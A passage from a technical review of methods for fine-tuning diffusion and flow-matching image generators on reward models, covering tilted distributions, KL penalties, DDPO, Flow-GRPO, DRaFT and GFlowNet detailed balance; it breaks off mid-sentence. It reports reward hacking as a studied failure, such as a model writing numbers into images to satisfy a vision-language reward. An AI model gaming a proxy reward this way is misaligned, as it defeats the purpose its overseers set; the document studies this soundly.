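# GFlowNet and optimal-control methods for fine-tuning diffusion and flow models with rewards

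## Diffusion models, rewards and the distribution to aim for

A text-to-image generator turns a written prompt and random numbers into a picture. Many of these generators are diffusion or flow matching models, which start from pure noise and remove the noise over a few dozen steps. Developers pretrain such a model on a very large collection of images, then often train it a little further so that its pictures score higher on some measure of quality. This second stage is called reward fine-tuning, and the model before this stage is called the base model.

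The literature on reward fine-tuning uses "alignment" narrowly, to mean fitting a generator to a reward that stands in for human preference. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes the task as "aligning models with human preference". Pretraining data are noisy and differ from what users ask for, so the base model miscounts objects, distorts limbs, misses the styles people like and sometimes produces harmful content. The reward r(x) is a number assigned to a finished picture x, usually by another neural network.

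Several popular fine-tuning methods maximise the reward. Another family trains the model to sample from a chosen probability distribution over pictures, most often the base model's distribution with extra weight on high-reward pictures. These methods take their training equations from the theory of generative flow networks (GFlowNets) and from optimal control. GFlowNets are samplers trained to produce each object with probability proportional to a given positive score. Optimal control is the mathematics of steering a system over time to minimise a given objective.

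### From noise to picture

Let time t run from 0, pure noise, to 1, the finished picture. (Several papers run the clock the other way.) Diffusion and flow matching models learn from the same exercise. Take a picture x₁ from the training data, draw noise ε from a standard normal distribution, and mix the two:

x_t = a_t·x₁ + b_t·ε

The weight a_t rises from 0 to 1 while b_t falls from 1 to 0.

In a diffusion model, a network learns to estimate the noise in x_t. Generation starts from noise alone. At each step the network estimates the noise, and the sampler removes some of it and adds a smaller amount of fresh randomness. The same starting noise can therefore end in different pictures. With ever smaller steps the procedure becomes a stochastic differential equation (SDE),

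dX = drift(X, t) dt + σ(t) dB,

where B is Brownian motion, a continuous random jitter, and σ(t) sets its size.

The drift depends on the model only through the score, s(x, t) = ∇ log p_t(x), where p_t is the density of noisy states at time t. The score points in the direction in which this density increases fastest. *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020) formulated generation this way and showed that the SDE from noise to data needs only the score. A network that predicts noise also provides the score, because the score equals minus the expected noise divided by b_t.

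Flow matching replaces the noise estimate with a velocity. The usual mixture is a straight line, a_t = t and b_t = 1 − t, along which x_t travels from ε to x₁ at the constant velocity x₁ − ε. The network v(x_t, t) learns this velocity by ordinary regression. Many such lines pass through the same noisy state, and x_t and t don't determine which line produced it, so the network learns their average velocity. Generation then follows an ordinary differential equation (ODE), dX/dt = v(X, t), with no randomness after the first draw. The simplest solver, Euler's, repeats x_{t+Δt} = x_t + Δt·v(x_t, t). *Value Gradient Guidance for Flow Matching Alignment* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) uses 20 such steps for Stable Diffusion 3, an openly available flow matching model. Training does not require solving the ODE, and *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (Nahim, Khan and Ju, 2026)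 lists this among the main attractions of flow matching.

Either kind of model can also jump from a noisy state straight to a guess at the finished picture. For a flow model on the straight path, this one-step prediction is a single long Euler step:

x̂₁(x, t) = x + (1 − t)·v(x, t)

The one-step prediction is the average of all the clean pictures that could have led to the noisy state. Near t = 1, that average is close to one real picture. At t = 0, it is the mean of everything the model might draw for the prompt, which is a blur. Xu and colleagues tested how well a reward model can judge these predictions by scoring them throughout 40-step generations from different random seeds. All the scores were low up to step 15. The better pictures began to stand out between steps 15 and 30, but the scores could generally separate good outcomes from bad ones only after step 30. Many methods have this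 weakness because they use the reward of the one-step prediction at noisy states.

Because a_t and b_t are known, noise estimate, score, velocity and one-step prediction all convert into each other. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, give the conversions; the one-step prediction, for instance, is (x + b_t²·s(x, t))/a_t. They also show that any mixture of this type is the straight-line one after a change of clock and a rescaling. Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024), in *Adjoint Matching*, use these facts to write both model types as one equation:

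dX = [κ_t·X + (σ(t)²/2 + η_t)·s(X, t)] dt + σ(t) dB

Here κ_t = a′_t/a_t and η_t = b_t(κ_t·b_t − b′_t), where the prime marks a time derivative. Setting σ = 0 recovers the flow model's ODE, and setting σ² = 2η_t gives the standard random sampler for diffusion models. Every choice of σ yields the same distribution of states at each time, so a flow model can run with random steps and a diffusion model without them. A result about the score therefore applies to both. However, σ changes how the finished picture depends on the starting noise, and at σ = 0 the noise determines the picture completely.

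### Reward models

Four reward models recur in the experiments. Aesthetic Score, from Schuhmann's *LAION-Aesthetics* (2022), predicts how people would rate an image from 1 to 10. It is a linear function of the image's representation in CLIP, OpenAI's network for comparing images with text, and does not depend on the prompt. The other three are trained on people's choices between images. ImageReward uses comparisons by recruited annotators. PickScore uses data from *Pick-a-Pic* (2023), collected through an app in which users wrote their own prompts and picked the better of two images. *Human Preference Score v2* (2023), or HPSv2, uses 798,090 choices over 433,760 pairs of images.

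To learn from people's choices, the network gives each picture a score r, and the probability that people prefer x to y is modelled as 1/(1 + exp(−(r(x) − r(y)))). Training raises the probability of the choices people made. The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged.

*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) compared how well the models' scores predict new choices, using a test set that includes real photographs and the output of newer generators. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

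| Reward model | Training signal | Underlying network | Uses the prompt | Accuracy on the HPSv3 test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Score | ratings from 1 to 10 | CLIP | no | 59.9% |
| ImageReward | 137,000 comparisons | BLIP, another image-text network | yes | 58.6% |
| PickScore | 584,000 comparisons | CLIP | yes | 65.6% |
| HPSv2 | 798,000 comparisons | CLIP | yes | 65.3% |

HPSv3, the newer model that Ma and colleagues trained on data of this kind, reached 76.9%. The older models do better on more familiar material, and HPSv2 reached 83.3% on the test set from its own dataset. People also disagree with each other. In Xu and colleagues' data, two annotators agreed on about 65% of pairs. A reward model is therefore a rough approximation of preferences that vary considerably between people, and a generator under training will move towards whatever the model scores highly. Domingo-Enrich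 and colleagues add that reward models, being neural networks, are open to adversarial examples, which are inputs that score highly despite visible artefacts.

### Measuring what the reward misses

The reward can rise without the pictures improving, so the experiments also measure diversity and prior preservation. Diversity is the variance, across a batch of the model's pictures, of their features in DreamSim, a network for judging how similar two images look to people. Prior preservation is how close the fine-tuned model's pictures stay to those of the base model. It is usually measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which summarises each of two image sets by the mean and covariance of its features in a standard vision network and computes the distance between the summaries. FID normally compares generated images with real ones, but in this literature the base model's pictures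 replace the real ones, and the distance is computed for each prompt and then averaged.

A fine-tuned model's FID is meaningful only in comparison with the base model's FID on the same prompts. *Efficient Diversity-Preserving Diffusion Alignment via Gradient-Informed GFlowNets* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) reports an FID for the base model of 216 on the prompts used with Aesthetic Score and 563 on the HPSv2 prompts. These values are far from zero even though the model has not changed, presumably because two small sets of images from one model never have the same statistics. The papers also measure diversity on different batch sizes, 64 images in the 2024 paper and 16 in the 2025 one.

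Even so, the measures easily detect gross failure. In the 2025 experiments on Stable Diffusion 3, Liu and colleagues ran ReFL, which trains the model directly on the reward's gradient, for 400 updates. Aesthetic Score rose from 5.99 to 10.00, but diversity fell from 0.231 to 0.056 and FID rose from 212 to 1,338. According to the same paper, an Aesthetic Score near 9 typically means that the model has completely forgotten its prior. This is an example of reward hacking, in which the score rises while the pictures get worse by the standards it was meant to capture.

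### The tilted distribution

The standard remedy is to charge the model for leaving the base distribution. The charge is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p ‖ q) = E_p[log(p(x)/q(x))],

the average, over samples from p, of the log ratio of the two densities. It is zero when p and q coincide and positive otherwise. It is infinite if p produces things that q never would. Fine-tuning then maximises

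J(p) = E_p[r(x)] − λ·KL(p ‖ p_base),

where the temperature λ says how dear a departure is. Many papers write β for 1/λ, and Lai and colleagues use β for λ itself.

This problem has an exact solution. Define

p*(x) = p_base(x)·exp(r(x)/λ)/Z, with Z = E_base[exp(r(x)/λ)],

where the constant Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Rearranging gives r(x) = λ log(p*(x)/p_base(x)) + λ log Z. Put this into J, and the base density cancels:

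J(p) = λ log Z − λ·KL(p ‖ p*)

The first term does not depend on p, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when p = p*. So the best distribution is p*, the base distribution reweighted by exp(r/λ), known as the tilted distribution. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) derives the same result with Lagrange multipliers. The constant that preference data leave undetermined does not change p*, because it multiplies every weight by the same factor and Z cancels it. The scale of the reward does matter, because doubling r has the same effect as halving λ. A value of λ that suits one reward model may therefore not suit another.

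Suppose a base model makes only two types of picture. Type A has probability 0.9 and reward 0; type B has probability 0.1 and reward 2. With λ = 1, the tilted distribution gives A a weight of 0.9 and B a weight of 0.1·e² ≈ 0.739, so B has probability 0.739/1.639 ≈ 0.451. Maximising the reward alone would give B probability 1. A GFlowNet is traditionally trained to sample in proportion to a positive reward R(x), ignoring the base model. With r = log R, that gives B probability e²/(1 + e²) ≈ 0.881.

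| Distribution | Probability of B | Expected reward | KL from base | J at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0 | 0.200 |
| Reward maximisation | 1.000 | 2.000 | 2.303 | −0.303 |
| Proportional to reward | 0.881 | 1.762 | 1.675 | 0.086 |
| Tilted | 0.451 | 0.902 | 0.408 | 0.494 |

Reward maximisation and sampling by reward alone both score worse on the objective J than the unchanged base model. The choice of λ sets how far the tilted distribution moves from the base: the probability of B is 0.858 at λ = 0.5 and 0.155 at λ = 4. Lai and colleagues describe the same trade-off in real models, where a small λ concentrates the model on high rewards at the risk of reward hacking, and a large λ keeps it near the base with little gain. The example also makes the two measures harder to interpret, because the tilted distribution splits the pictures more evenly than the base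 model did, which increases diversity in the plain sense, and it differs from the base by design. Even a perfect method would therefore have a higher FID than the base model.

In a second example, the sample is continuous and the tilted distribution can be calculated exactly. Let the base model produce numbers from N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and let r(x) = x. The tilted density is proportional to exp(−x²/2 + x/λ). Completing the square turns this into a constant times exp(−(x − 1/λ)²/2), so the tilted distribution is N(1/λ, 1), which is the base distribution shifted right by 1/λ. The other two targets do not exist, because x has no maximum and exp(x) has an infinite integral, so no distribution is proportional to it. Images pose a milder form of this problem. A reward model assigns scores even to pixel patterns that no sensible picture contains, and Liu and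 colleagues warn in the 2024 paper that training on the reward alone may make the model lose what it learned about natural images.

### The value of a noisy state

Knowing the target does not yet tell the sampler what to do at a half-finished picture, because the reward scores only finished ones. The missing quantity is the value,

V(x, t) = log E_base[exp(r(x₁)/λ) | x_t = x].

V is the logarithm of the average of exp(r/λ) over the pictures the base model would generate from the noisy state x. At t = 1 the picture is finished, so V = r/λ. In the two-type example, a state from which the base model is equally likely to produce A or B has V = log(0.5 + 0.5·e²) ≈ 1.43. This is higher than the average reward of 1 because the exponential gives extra weight to good outcomes.

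The value satisfies a recursion called the soft Bellman equation, which is the starting point for both *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024) and *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025). When the reward comes only at the end, exp(V) at one step equals the average of exp(V) at the next step under the base model. The optimal fine-tuned probability of a step from x to x′ is therefore the base model's probability times exp(V(x′) − V(x)), where each value is evaluated at its state's time step. This makes steps into higher-value states more likely, and the recursion guarantees that the probabilities still sum to one.

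For small steps this reweighting turns into a simple correction to the score. Take pictures from the tilted distribution and add noise to them in the usual way. The density of the noisy states at time t is

p*_t(x) = p_t(x)·exp(V(x, t))/Z,

because each noisy state gains weight according to the pictures that could lie behind it. Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to x removes Z:

s*(x, t) = s_base(x, t) + ∇V(x, t)

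The optimal score is the base score plus the value gradient ∇V. *Reward Score Matching* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses this identity as a common framework for many fine-tuning methods, including policy gradients, which need only reward values and not the reward's derivative. In a flow model, the corresponding correction to the velocity is η_t·∇V.

The derivation assumes that the pictures the base model would make from x are the ones that noising could have turned into x. This holds for the random sampler with σ² = 2η_t but not for the deterministic ODE, which makes exactly one picture from any state. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues, who treat fine-tuning as a stochastic optimal control problem, prove that when this assumption fails, a KL penalty on the sampler's steps can fail to produce the tilted distribution, and choose the noise schedule to prevent this. Notation also varies between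 papers. Control papers define the value as the remaining cost, so theirs has the opposite sign. GFlowNet papers use a flow function F, the unnormalised probability mass passing through a state.

An exact value gradient would require many completed pictures from every noisy state. The common shortcut is to replace the average over completions by the one-step prediction, V(x, t) ≈ r(x̂₁(x, t))/λ, and differentiate that. The normal example shows when the shortcut works. On the straight path, with D = t² + (1 − t)², the one-step prediction from a state x is t·x/D, and the exact value is

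V(x, t) = t·x/(λD) + (1 − t)²/(2λ²D).

The first term is the reward of the one-step prediction divided by λ. The second does not involve x, so its gradient is zero and the shortcut gives exactly t/(λD). Adding this to the base score, −x/D, gives −(x − t/λ)/D, which is correctly the score of noisy samples from N(1/λ, 1). This agreement depends on the reward being linear. With a curved reward, the reward of an average picture differs from the average reward over pictures, and the gap is widest early in generation, when the possible completions vary most.

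## Policy gradients and direct reward backpropagation

The two established ways of fine-tuning on a reward both adjust the network's weights θ to raise the average reward of its pictures. Neither computes the value gradient, which is the exact correction to the base model. Policy-gradient methods generate pictures, score them and make the denoising steps that led to high scores more likely. They are called zeroth-order because they use only the reward's values. Direct reward backpropagation is first-order because it also uses the reward's derivative with respect to the picture, which it backpropagates through the denoising steps to the weights.

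### Denoising as a decision process

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes a state, chooses an action and collects rewards. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) and *DPOK* (Fan, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) independently described denoising in these terms. The state is the prompt, the time t and the noisy image x_t. The action is the next, slightly cleaner image x_{t+Δt}. The policy, the rule for choosing actions, is the model's step distribution p_θ(x_{t+Δt} | x_t). The reward is r(x₁) at the last step and zero at every other step.

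The probability of a finished picture has no usable formula, because many denoising paths can end in the same picture. A single step is much simpler. It is a normal distribution whose mean μ_θ(x_t, t) comes from the network and whose standard deviation s_t is known, so its probability is easy to compute exactly. The probability of a whole path is the product

p_θ(path) = p(x₀)·∏_t p_θ(x_{t+Δt} | x_t),

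where x₀ is the starting noise. To differentiate the average reward, use the identity ∇p = p·∇log p. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the starting noise drops out because it does not depend on θ:

∇_θ E[r(x₁)] = E[r(x₁)·Σ_t ∇_θ log p_θ(x_{t+Δt} | x_t)]

This is the REINFORCE estimator, the simplest policy gradient. The reward appears only as a multiplier, so it can come from a program that has no derivative. If the sampler draws noise ε at a step, so that x_{t+Δt} = μ_θ + s_t·ε, the derivative of the step's log-probability with respect to the mean is ε/s_t. The update therefore moves the mean in the direction of that noise, in proportion to the reward of the finished picture.

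### How noisy the estimate is

A model with a single step and a single number shows the difficulty. Let x = θ + σε and r(x) = x. The average reward is θ, so the true gradient is 1. The estimate from one sample is

r·ε/σ = (θ + σε)·ε/σ = θε/σ + ε².

Its mean is 1, as it should be, but its variance is θ²/σ² + 2. At θ = 1 and σ = 0.1 the variance is 102, so a standard error of 0.1 would take 10,200 samples. Almost all of the variance comes from the term θε/σ. Every sample has a reward near 1, so each one pushes θ strongly in the direction of its own noise, and these pushes cancel only on average.

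Subtracting θ from the reward removes that term. Such a constant is called a baseline, and subtracting it doesn't change the mean of the estimate because ε averages to zero. The remaining term, ε², has variance 2, so 200 samples now suffice. Differentiating the reward reduces the variance to zero, because x = θ + σε and so the derivative of r with respect to θ is exactly 1 for every sample.

The baseline helps less in high dimensions. Let x have d components and let r(x) = a·x, where a is a unit vector. After subtracting the baseline, the estimate is (a·ε)ε. Its mean is a, the true gradient. Its variance is 2 along a and 1 in each of the d − 1 directions that do not affect the reward, for a total of d + 1. Stable Diffusion 1.4 denoises a compressed image of 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 numbers, so the total variance would be 16,385 for a gradient of length 1. The derivative of the reward is again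 exactly a, with no variance. This comparison overstates the problem in real training, where all steps and prompts share one set of weights, which cannot follow each of these directions separately. But it explains why zeroth-order methods need so many images.

### DDPO and clipping

Denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), a method from Black and colleagues, takes each image's reward, subtracts a running mean of the rewards for the same prompt, and divides by their standard deviation. The result is the advantage A, which is positive when the image scores above that mean.

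Each round of DDPO generates 256 pictures and makes four updates from them. After the first update, the pictures come from a slightly outdated model. DDPO corrects for this by weighting each step with the ratio ρ = p_θ/p_old, where p_old is the step's probability under the model that generated it. This correction becomes unreliable when the two models differ too much, so DDPO borrows a limit from proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and maximises the average of

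min(ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − c, 1 + c)·A),

where clip forces ρ into the given range. Once a good step is more than 1 + c times as likely as before, making it likelier still brings no gain. The same holds for a bad step once its ratio falls below 1 − c. Black and colleagues needed c = 0.0001, a very small range by the standards of reinforcement learning.

Reward-weighted regression repeats ordinary diffusion training on generated pictures, giving more weight to those with high rewards. DDPO outperformed it on all three rewards used to compare them, including JPEG file size, which can't be controlled through the prompt. In another experiment, a vision-language model described each picture, and the reward measured how well the description matched the prompt. The base model never succeeded at "a dolphin riding a bike", so training on this prompt alone would have provided no signal, but training on many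 prompts together improved results even in such cases.

DDPO has no KL penalty. Rewarding large file sizes eventually produced images of pure high-frequency noise. Training on prompts that asked for a number of animals taught the diffusion model to write the number in the image, as in "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles, because the vision-language model used in the reward relied on the text. Black and colleagues chose the last usable checkpoint by eye. They also cited work on language models suggesting that a KL penalty might be no more effective than early stopping.

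### DPOK and the KL penalty

Fan and colleagues did add a penalty. The KL divergence between the finished pictures of the two models is as hard to compute as the probability of a picture, so DPOK uses an upper bound, the sum of the divergences at each step:

KL(p_θ(x₁) ‖ p_base(x₁)) ≤ Σ_t E[KL(p_θ(x_{t+Δt} | x_t) ‖ p_base(x_{t+Δt} | x_t))]

For normal steps with equal variance, each term is simply |μ_θ − μ_base|²/(2s_t²).

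With this penalty, a policy gradient can target the tilted distribution. The sum on the right is the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and base models' distributions over whole denoising paths, so the average reward minus λ times this sum has the same form as the objective J. The optimal model therefore reweights the base model's paths by exp(r/λ). The final images follow the tilted distribution if they are independent of the starting noise. This condition is needed because training cannot change the noise distribution.

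DPOK's update only approximates this. For efficiency, Fan and colleagues left out the gradient term that accounts for how early steps affect later penalties. The update for an early step therefore reflects the reward it leads to, but not the penalties for the later departures from the base model that produce that reward.

The KL penalty still helped in practice. When Fan and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on ImageReward with the prompt "A green colored rabbit", the colours became oversaturated and the shapes unnatural without the penalty. With the penalty, training on 183 prompts raised ImageReward from 0.13 to 0.58, while Aesthetic Score barely changed, from 5.31 to 5.35. After training, the prompt "Four roses" produced flowers instead of pictures related to the whiskey of that name. Black and colleagues later ran DDPO on DPOK's four test prompts and got higher ImageReward scores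 without a KL penalty, though for one prompt Aesthetic Score began to fall within 25,000 reward evaluations.

### Flow-GRPO

Policy gradients need random steps to explore and to provide step probabilities that training can raise, but a flow model's ODE is deterministic. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) therefore replaces the ODE during training with an equivalent SDE, which the pretrained velocity network can already run. The noise level is σ(t) = a·√((1 − t)/t), with a = 0.7. With a = 0.1, the model explored too little and learned slowly, while too much noise ruined the images and left no reward to learn from.

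The GRPO in Flow-GRPO stands for group relative policy optimization, a method from language-model training. For each prompt, the model generates a group of 24 images. Each image's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. The method also uses PPO clipping and a KL penalty at each step. Liu and colleagues cut the number of denoising steps used to generate training images from 40 to 10. The resulting images have visible artefacts, but the method only has to rank them within a group, and training became more than four times faster with no loss in the final reward.

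The main test was GenEval, a benchmark that uses an object detector to check whether a picture has the right objects, numbers, colours and positions. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score rose from 0.63 to 0.95, compared with 0.84 for GPT-4o. Its counting score rose from 0.50 to 0.95 and its position score from 0.24 to 0.99. Some of the improvement carried over to harder prompts, as training on two to four objects raised accuracy on five or six from 0.13 to 0.48. Because the reward is computed by counting detected boxes and applying rules, it can be optimized with policy gradients but not with direct backpropagation.

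Liu and colleagues trained with and without the KL penalty and measured quality on a separate set of prompts. One of their measures, DeQA, uses a language model to score blur, damaged texture and similar defects.

| Training reward | KL penalty | Score on that reward | Aesthetic Score | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | GenEval 0.63, PickScore 21.72 | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 |
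| GenEval | no | 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| GenEval | yes | 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| PickScore | no | 23.41 | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | yes | 23.31 | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

With the GenEval reward, the KL penalty prevented most of the loss in quality without lowering the final score, although training took longer. This is evidence that a KL penalty does more than early stopping would. With PickScore, the quality scores look fine with or without the penalty, probably because they measure much the same thing as PickScore. But without the penalty, different random seeds gave nearly identical pictures in a single style.

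However, Flow-GRPO does not target the tilted distribution exactly. Dividing by the group's standard deviation changes the temperature from prompt to prompt, so the KL penalty keeps the model least close to the base model on prompts whose pictures all score alike. Training also uses the SDE, while the finished model can be sampled with the ODE, as it is for the paper's sample pictures. In the normal example with base N(0, 1) and r(x) = x, suppose the velocity exactly maximises the KL-penalised objective for the SDE with very small steps. Running the ODE with this velocity gives a mean of 4/((2 + a²)λ). For a = √2, the standard random sampler of diffusion models, this is the correct 1/λ. For a = 0.7 it is 1.61/λ, which is 61% too large.

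### What the successors changed

Ping, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Flow-DPPO*, found a fault in the clipping. PPO's limit is supposed to stop the new model from moving too far from the old one, but it checks this with the ratio ρ for a single random sample. Let δ be the shift in a step's mean, so that the true divergence is KL = |δ|²/(2s²). If the old model drew the noise ε, then

log ρ = ε·δ/s − |δ|²/(2s²).

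The second term is exactly minus the KL divergence. The first is random, with standard deviation |δ|/s. If the KL divergence is 0.005, log ρ has a mean of −0.005 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so the noise is 20 times larger than the KL divergence. The typical ratio is also slightly below 1, which makes the clipping too loose for good pictures and too strict for bad ones.

Flow-DPPO computes the KL divergence exactly from the two means, which training already calculates. It blocks an update only if the divergence is above a threshold and the update would increase it further. Ping and colleagues report higher rewards for the same distance from the base model, less forgetting, and stable training over several passes through the same images, where training with ratio clipping deteriorates. *OP-GRPO* (2026) also tries to reuse older samples, using importance weights to correct for their age.

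Another weakness is that every step of a path receives the same advantage, whether it helped or not. *Fine-tuning Flow Matching Generative Models with Intermediate Feedback* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) trains a second network to predict the final reward from a noisy state and uses the prediction as the baseline. The same final reward then gives a larger advantage when the predicted reward was lower. This network learns the ordinary average of the reward, not the exponential average in V. Training it alongside the generator can also fail badly, so the generator's updates don't use its predictions for roughly the first 500 training steps.

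Other successors avoid random denoising steps altogether. *Neighbor GRPO* (2025) keeps the ODE and does without the conversion to an SDE. DiffusionNFT and AdvantageFlow, which Tang, Xie and Lin (2026) describe in *MeanFlowAdvantage*, do not use step probabilities at all. They generate finished pictures, add noise to them again and train the network to predict the good ones and move away from the bad ones. AdvantageFlow's loss is

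A·|f_θ − x₁|² + γ·|f_θ − f_old|² + λ_ref·|f_θ − f_base|²,

where f is the one-step prediction of the current, the previous or the base model, and γ and λ_ref set the strength of the two restraints. Tang and colleagues adapted this loss to generators that need only four steps. They also worked out which distribution it aims at in the ideal case. With λ_ref = 0, each round multiplies the previous model's probabilities by a factor proportional to γ + A. The weights are linear in the advantage, whereas the tilted distribution has exponential ones, and they build up from round to round because nothing ties the model to its original starting point.

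### Backpropagating the reward

A deterministic sampler is a long chain of network evaluations, so for fixed starting noise the final image is a differentiable function of the weights. If the reward is also differentiable, the chain rule gives the gradient of r(x₁) directly. Fan and colleagues considered this approach for DPOK but expected it to need too much memory and to be numerically unstable. Both problems do occur, and the two best-known methods deal with them by differentiating through only a small part of the chain.

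ReFL, from Xu and colleagues, runs most of a 40-step generation without recording gradients. It stops at a random step between 30 and 40, predicts the final image in one step, scores that prediction with ImageReward, and backpropagates through that single network evaluation. It stops this late because that is when ImageReward's scores can distinguish good images from bad ones. To limit overfitting, ReFL alternates these updates with ordinary diffusion training on real images.

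*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) introduces DRaFT, which always completes the generation and scores the finished picture. DRaFT can differentiate through all 50 steps. To save memory, it stores only the noisy picture at each step and recomputes the rest, and it trains LoRA weights, which are small matrices added to a frozen network. DRaFT-K differentiates through only the last K steps. DRaFT-LV differentiates through only the last step, but adds fresh noise to the finished picture twice and averages over the results, which makes learning about twice as fast for 10% more computation.

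Less differentiation turned out to work better. The table gives the average HPSv2 score on that reward's own benchmark after training on it.

| Model | Steps differentiated | HPSv2 score |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 (base) | – | 0.270 |
| DRaFT-50 | all 50 | 0.303 |
| DRaFT-10 | last 10 | 0.343 |
| DRaFT-5 | last 5 | 0.350 |
| DRaFT-1 | last 1 | 0.347 |
| DRaFT-LV | last 1, averaged | 0.354 |
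| ReFL | one random late step | 0.343 |

Clark and colleagues found that gradients grow explosively as they are backpropagated through more sampling steps. Truncating the backpropagation avoids this but changes the direction of the update: the gradient backpropagated through one step is almost at right angles to the gradient backpropagated through more than 30. Training on the last step still affects the whole generation, because the model uses the same weights at every step. Applying the new weights only in the last two steps changes the output little, and substantial changes require applying them in at least the last 10 to 20. Xu and colleagues had reported that training on the last step alone was very unstable and gave bad results, but DRaFT-1 trains this way and slightly outperforms ReFL. Differences between the two set-ups, such as the use of LoRA, may explain the conflicting results.

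The main advantage of reward backpropagation is speed. Clark and colleagues report that on Aesthetic Score, DRaFT learned more than 200 times faster than DDPO, which reached 7.4 after 50,000 reward evaluations. The variance example suggests that this is because a policy gradient uses one number from each picture, while the derivative shows how to improve every component of the picture. Requiring a derivative also excludes fewer rewards than one might expect. Clark and colleagues rewrote JPEG compression in differentiable form and used an object detector's confidence scores to remove people from pictures of a market.

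DRaFT maximizes only the average reward, which is highest when all the probability for a prompt is on the highest-scoring pictures. Nothing in the update counteracts this. It pushes each picture toward higher reward regardless of how likely the picture was under the base model or how many others are becoming similar to it. In the aesthetic experiments, the pictures improved at first and then became nearly identical. Backpropagation makes this collapse happen sooner, but the collapse comes more from the objective than from the use of derivatives, since Flow-GRPO lost its diversity on PickScore in the same way when it had no KL penalty.

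Clark and colleagues tried several remedies. Randomly disabling up to 95% of the reward model's units did not prevent the collapse, and a bonus for differences between images made them overly stylised. They also tried a KL penalty, but computed it only at the last denoising step, whereas the penalty that leads to the tilted distribution applies to whole paths. Multiplying the LoRA weights by a number below 1 after training worked best. This moves the model part of the way back to the base model, and users can easily adjust how far, but the method does not target a defined distribution.

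## Detailed balance with black-box rewards

Policy-gradient training with a KL penalty aims for the tilted distribution, but practical versions reach it only approximately. GFlowNet training starts from this target distribution and imposes an equation on each step of generation. If the equation holds everywhere, the finished samples follow the target exactly. The equation uses only the reward's values, so the reward can be a black box, such as a program that measures file size.

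### Sampling in proportion to reward

Bengio, Jain and colleagues introduced GFlowNets in *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (2021) to propose batches of molecules for laboratory tests in drug discovery. The reward is a quick estimate of how well a molecule will do, and the molecule with the best estimate may still fail in the laboratory. A varied batch of high-scoring candidates is therefore more useful than the many copies of the top one that reward maximisation tends to produce. Markov chain Monte Carlo, the standard way to sample from an unnormalised density, repeatedly makes small random changes to a candidate and can take very long to get from one high-reward region to another. A GFlowNet does this search during training. Afterwards it builds each object x from scratch in a short series of steps, with probability R(x)/Z, where R(x)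 is the positive reward and Z is the sum of the rewards of all possible objects.

Each partly built object is a state, and no path visits a state twice. The forward policy P_F(s′|s) is the probability of going from state s to state s′ while building. The backward policy P_B(s|s′) runs the other way and gives the probability of each possible predecessor s of s′. The flow function F(s) is the unnormalised probability mass passing through s. Bengio, Lahlou and colleagues (2021), in *GFlowNet Foundations*, compare it to liquid that enters at the initial state s₀ and divides at every branch, so that the amount arriving at each finished object equals its reward. They also introduced the detailed balance condition for training:

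P_F(s′|s)·F(s) = P_B(s|s′)·F(s′), with F(x) = R(x) for finished objects.

Both sides of the detailed balance equation give the flow along a single step, one calculated from the state where the step starts and the other from the state where it ends. The first GFlowNet paper instead equated the total flow into each state with the total flow out, which requires a sum over all neighbouring states. A noisy image has infinitely many neighbours, so detailed balance suits diffusion much better because it avoids this sum.

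### Why balance at each step fixes the final distribution

Take a graph in which s₀ leads to a or b, a leads to x or y, and b leads only to y. Let R(x) = 1 and R(y) = 2, and let the backward policy send half of y's flow to a and half to b. Then F(a) = 1 + 1 = 2, F(b) = 1 and F(s₀) = 3. Detailed balance determines the forward policy, which moves from s₀ to a with probability 2/3 and to b with probability 1/3. From a, it moves to x or y with equal probability. The probability of reaching x is therefore 2/3 · 1/2 = 1/3, and the probability of reaching y is 1/3 through a plus 1/3 through b, or 2/3. These probabilities are proportional to the rewards.

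The general argument multiplies the conditions for the steps s₀ → s and s → x. The intermediate flow F(s) appears on both sides and cancels:

F(s₀)·P_F(s|s₀)·P_F(x|s) = R(x)·P_B(s|x)·P_B(s₀|s)

Summing over every intermediate state s gives F(s₀) times the probability of x on the left and, because backward probabilities sum to one, R(x) on the right. So x has probability R(x)/F(s₀), and since the probabilities of all objects also sum to one, F(s₀) must be Z. The same argument works for longer paths.

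The backward policy prevents double counting. If each state were instead weighted by the total reward reachable from it, 3 for a and 2 for b, the probability of x would fall to 3/5 · 1/3 = 1/5, because two paths lead to y and only one to x. Bengio, Jain and colleagues proved that this simpler rule multiplies each object's weight by the number of paths leading to it. Any backward policy avoids this error, and the choice of policy affects only which paths the model uses to reach an object.

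### Denoising as a flow network

As in DDPO, the states are noisy images. The denoising step p_θ(x_{t+Δt} | x_t) is the forward policy. The backward policy is the noising step q(x_t | x_{t+Δt}), which has a known formula and needs no training. Detailed balance becomes

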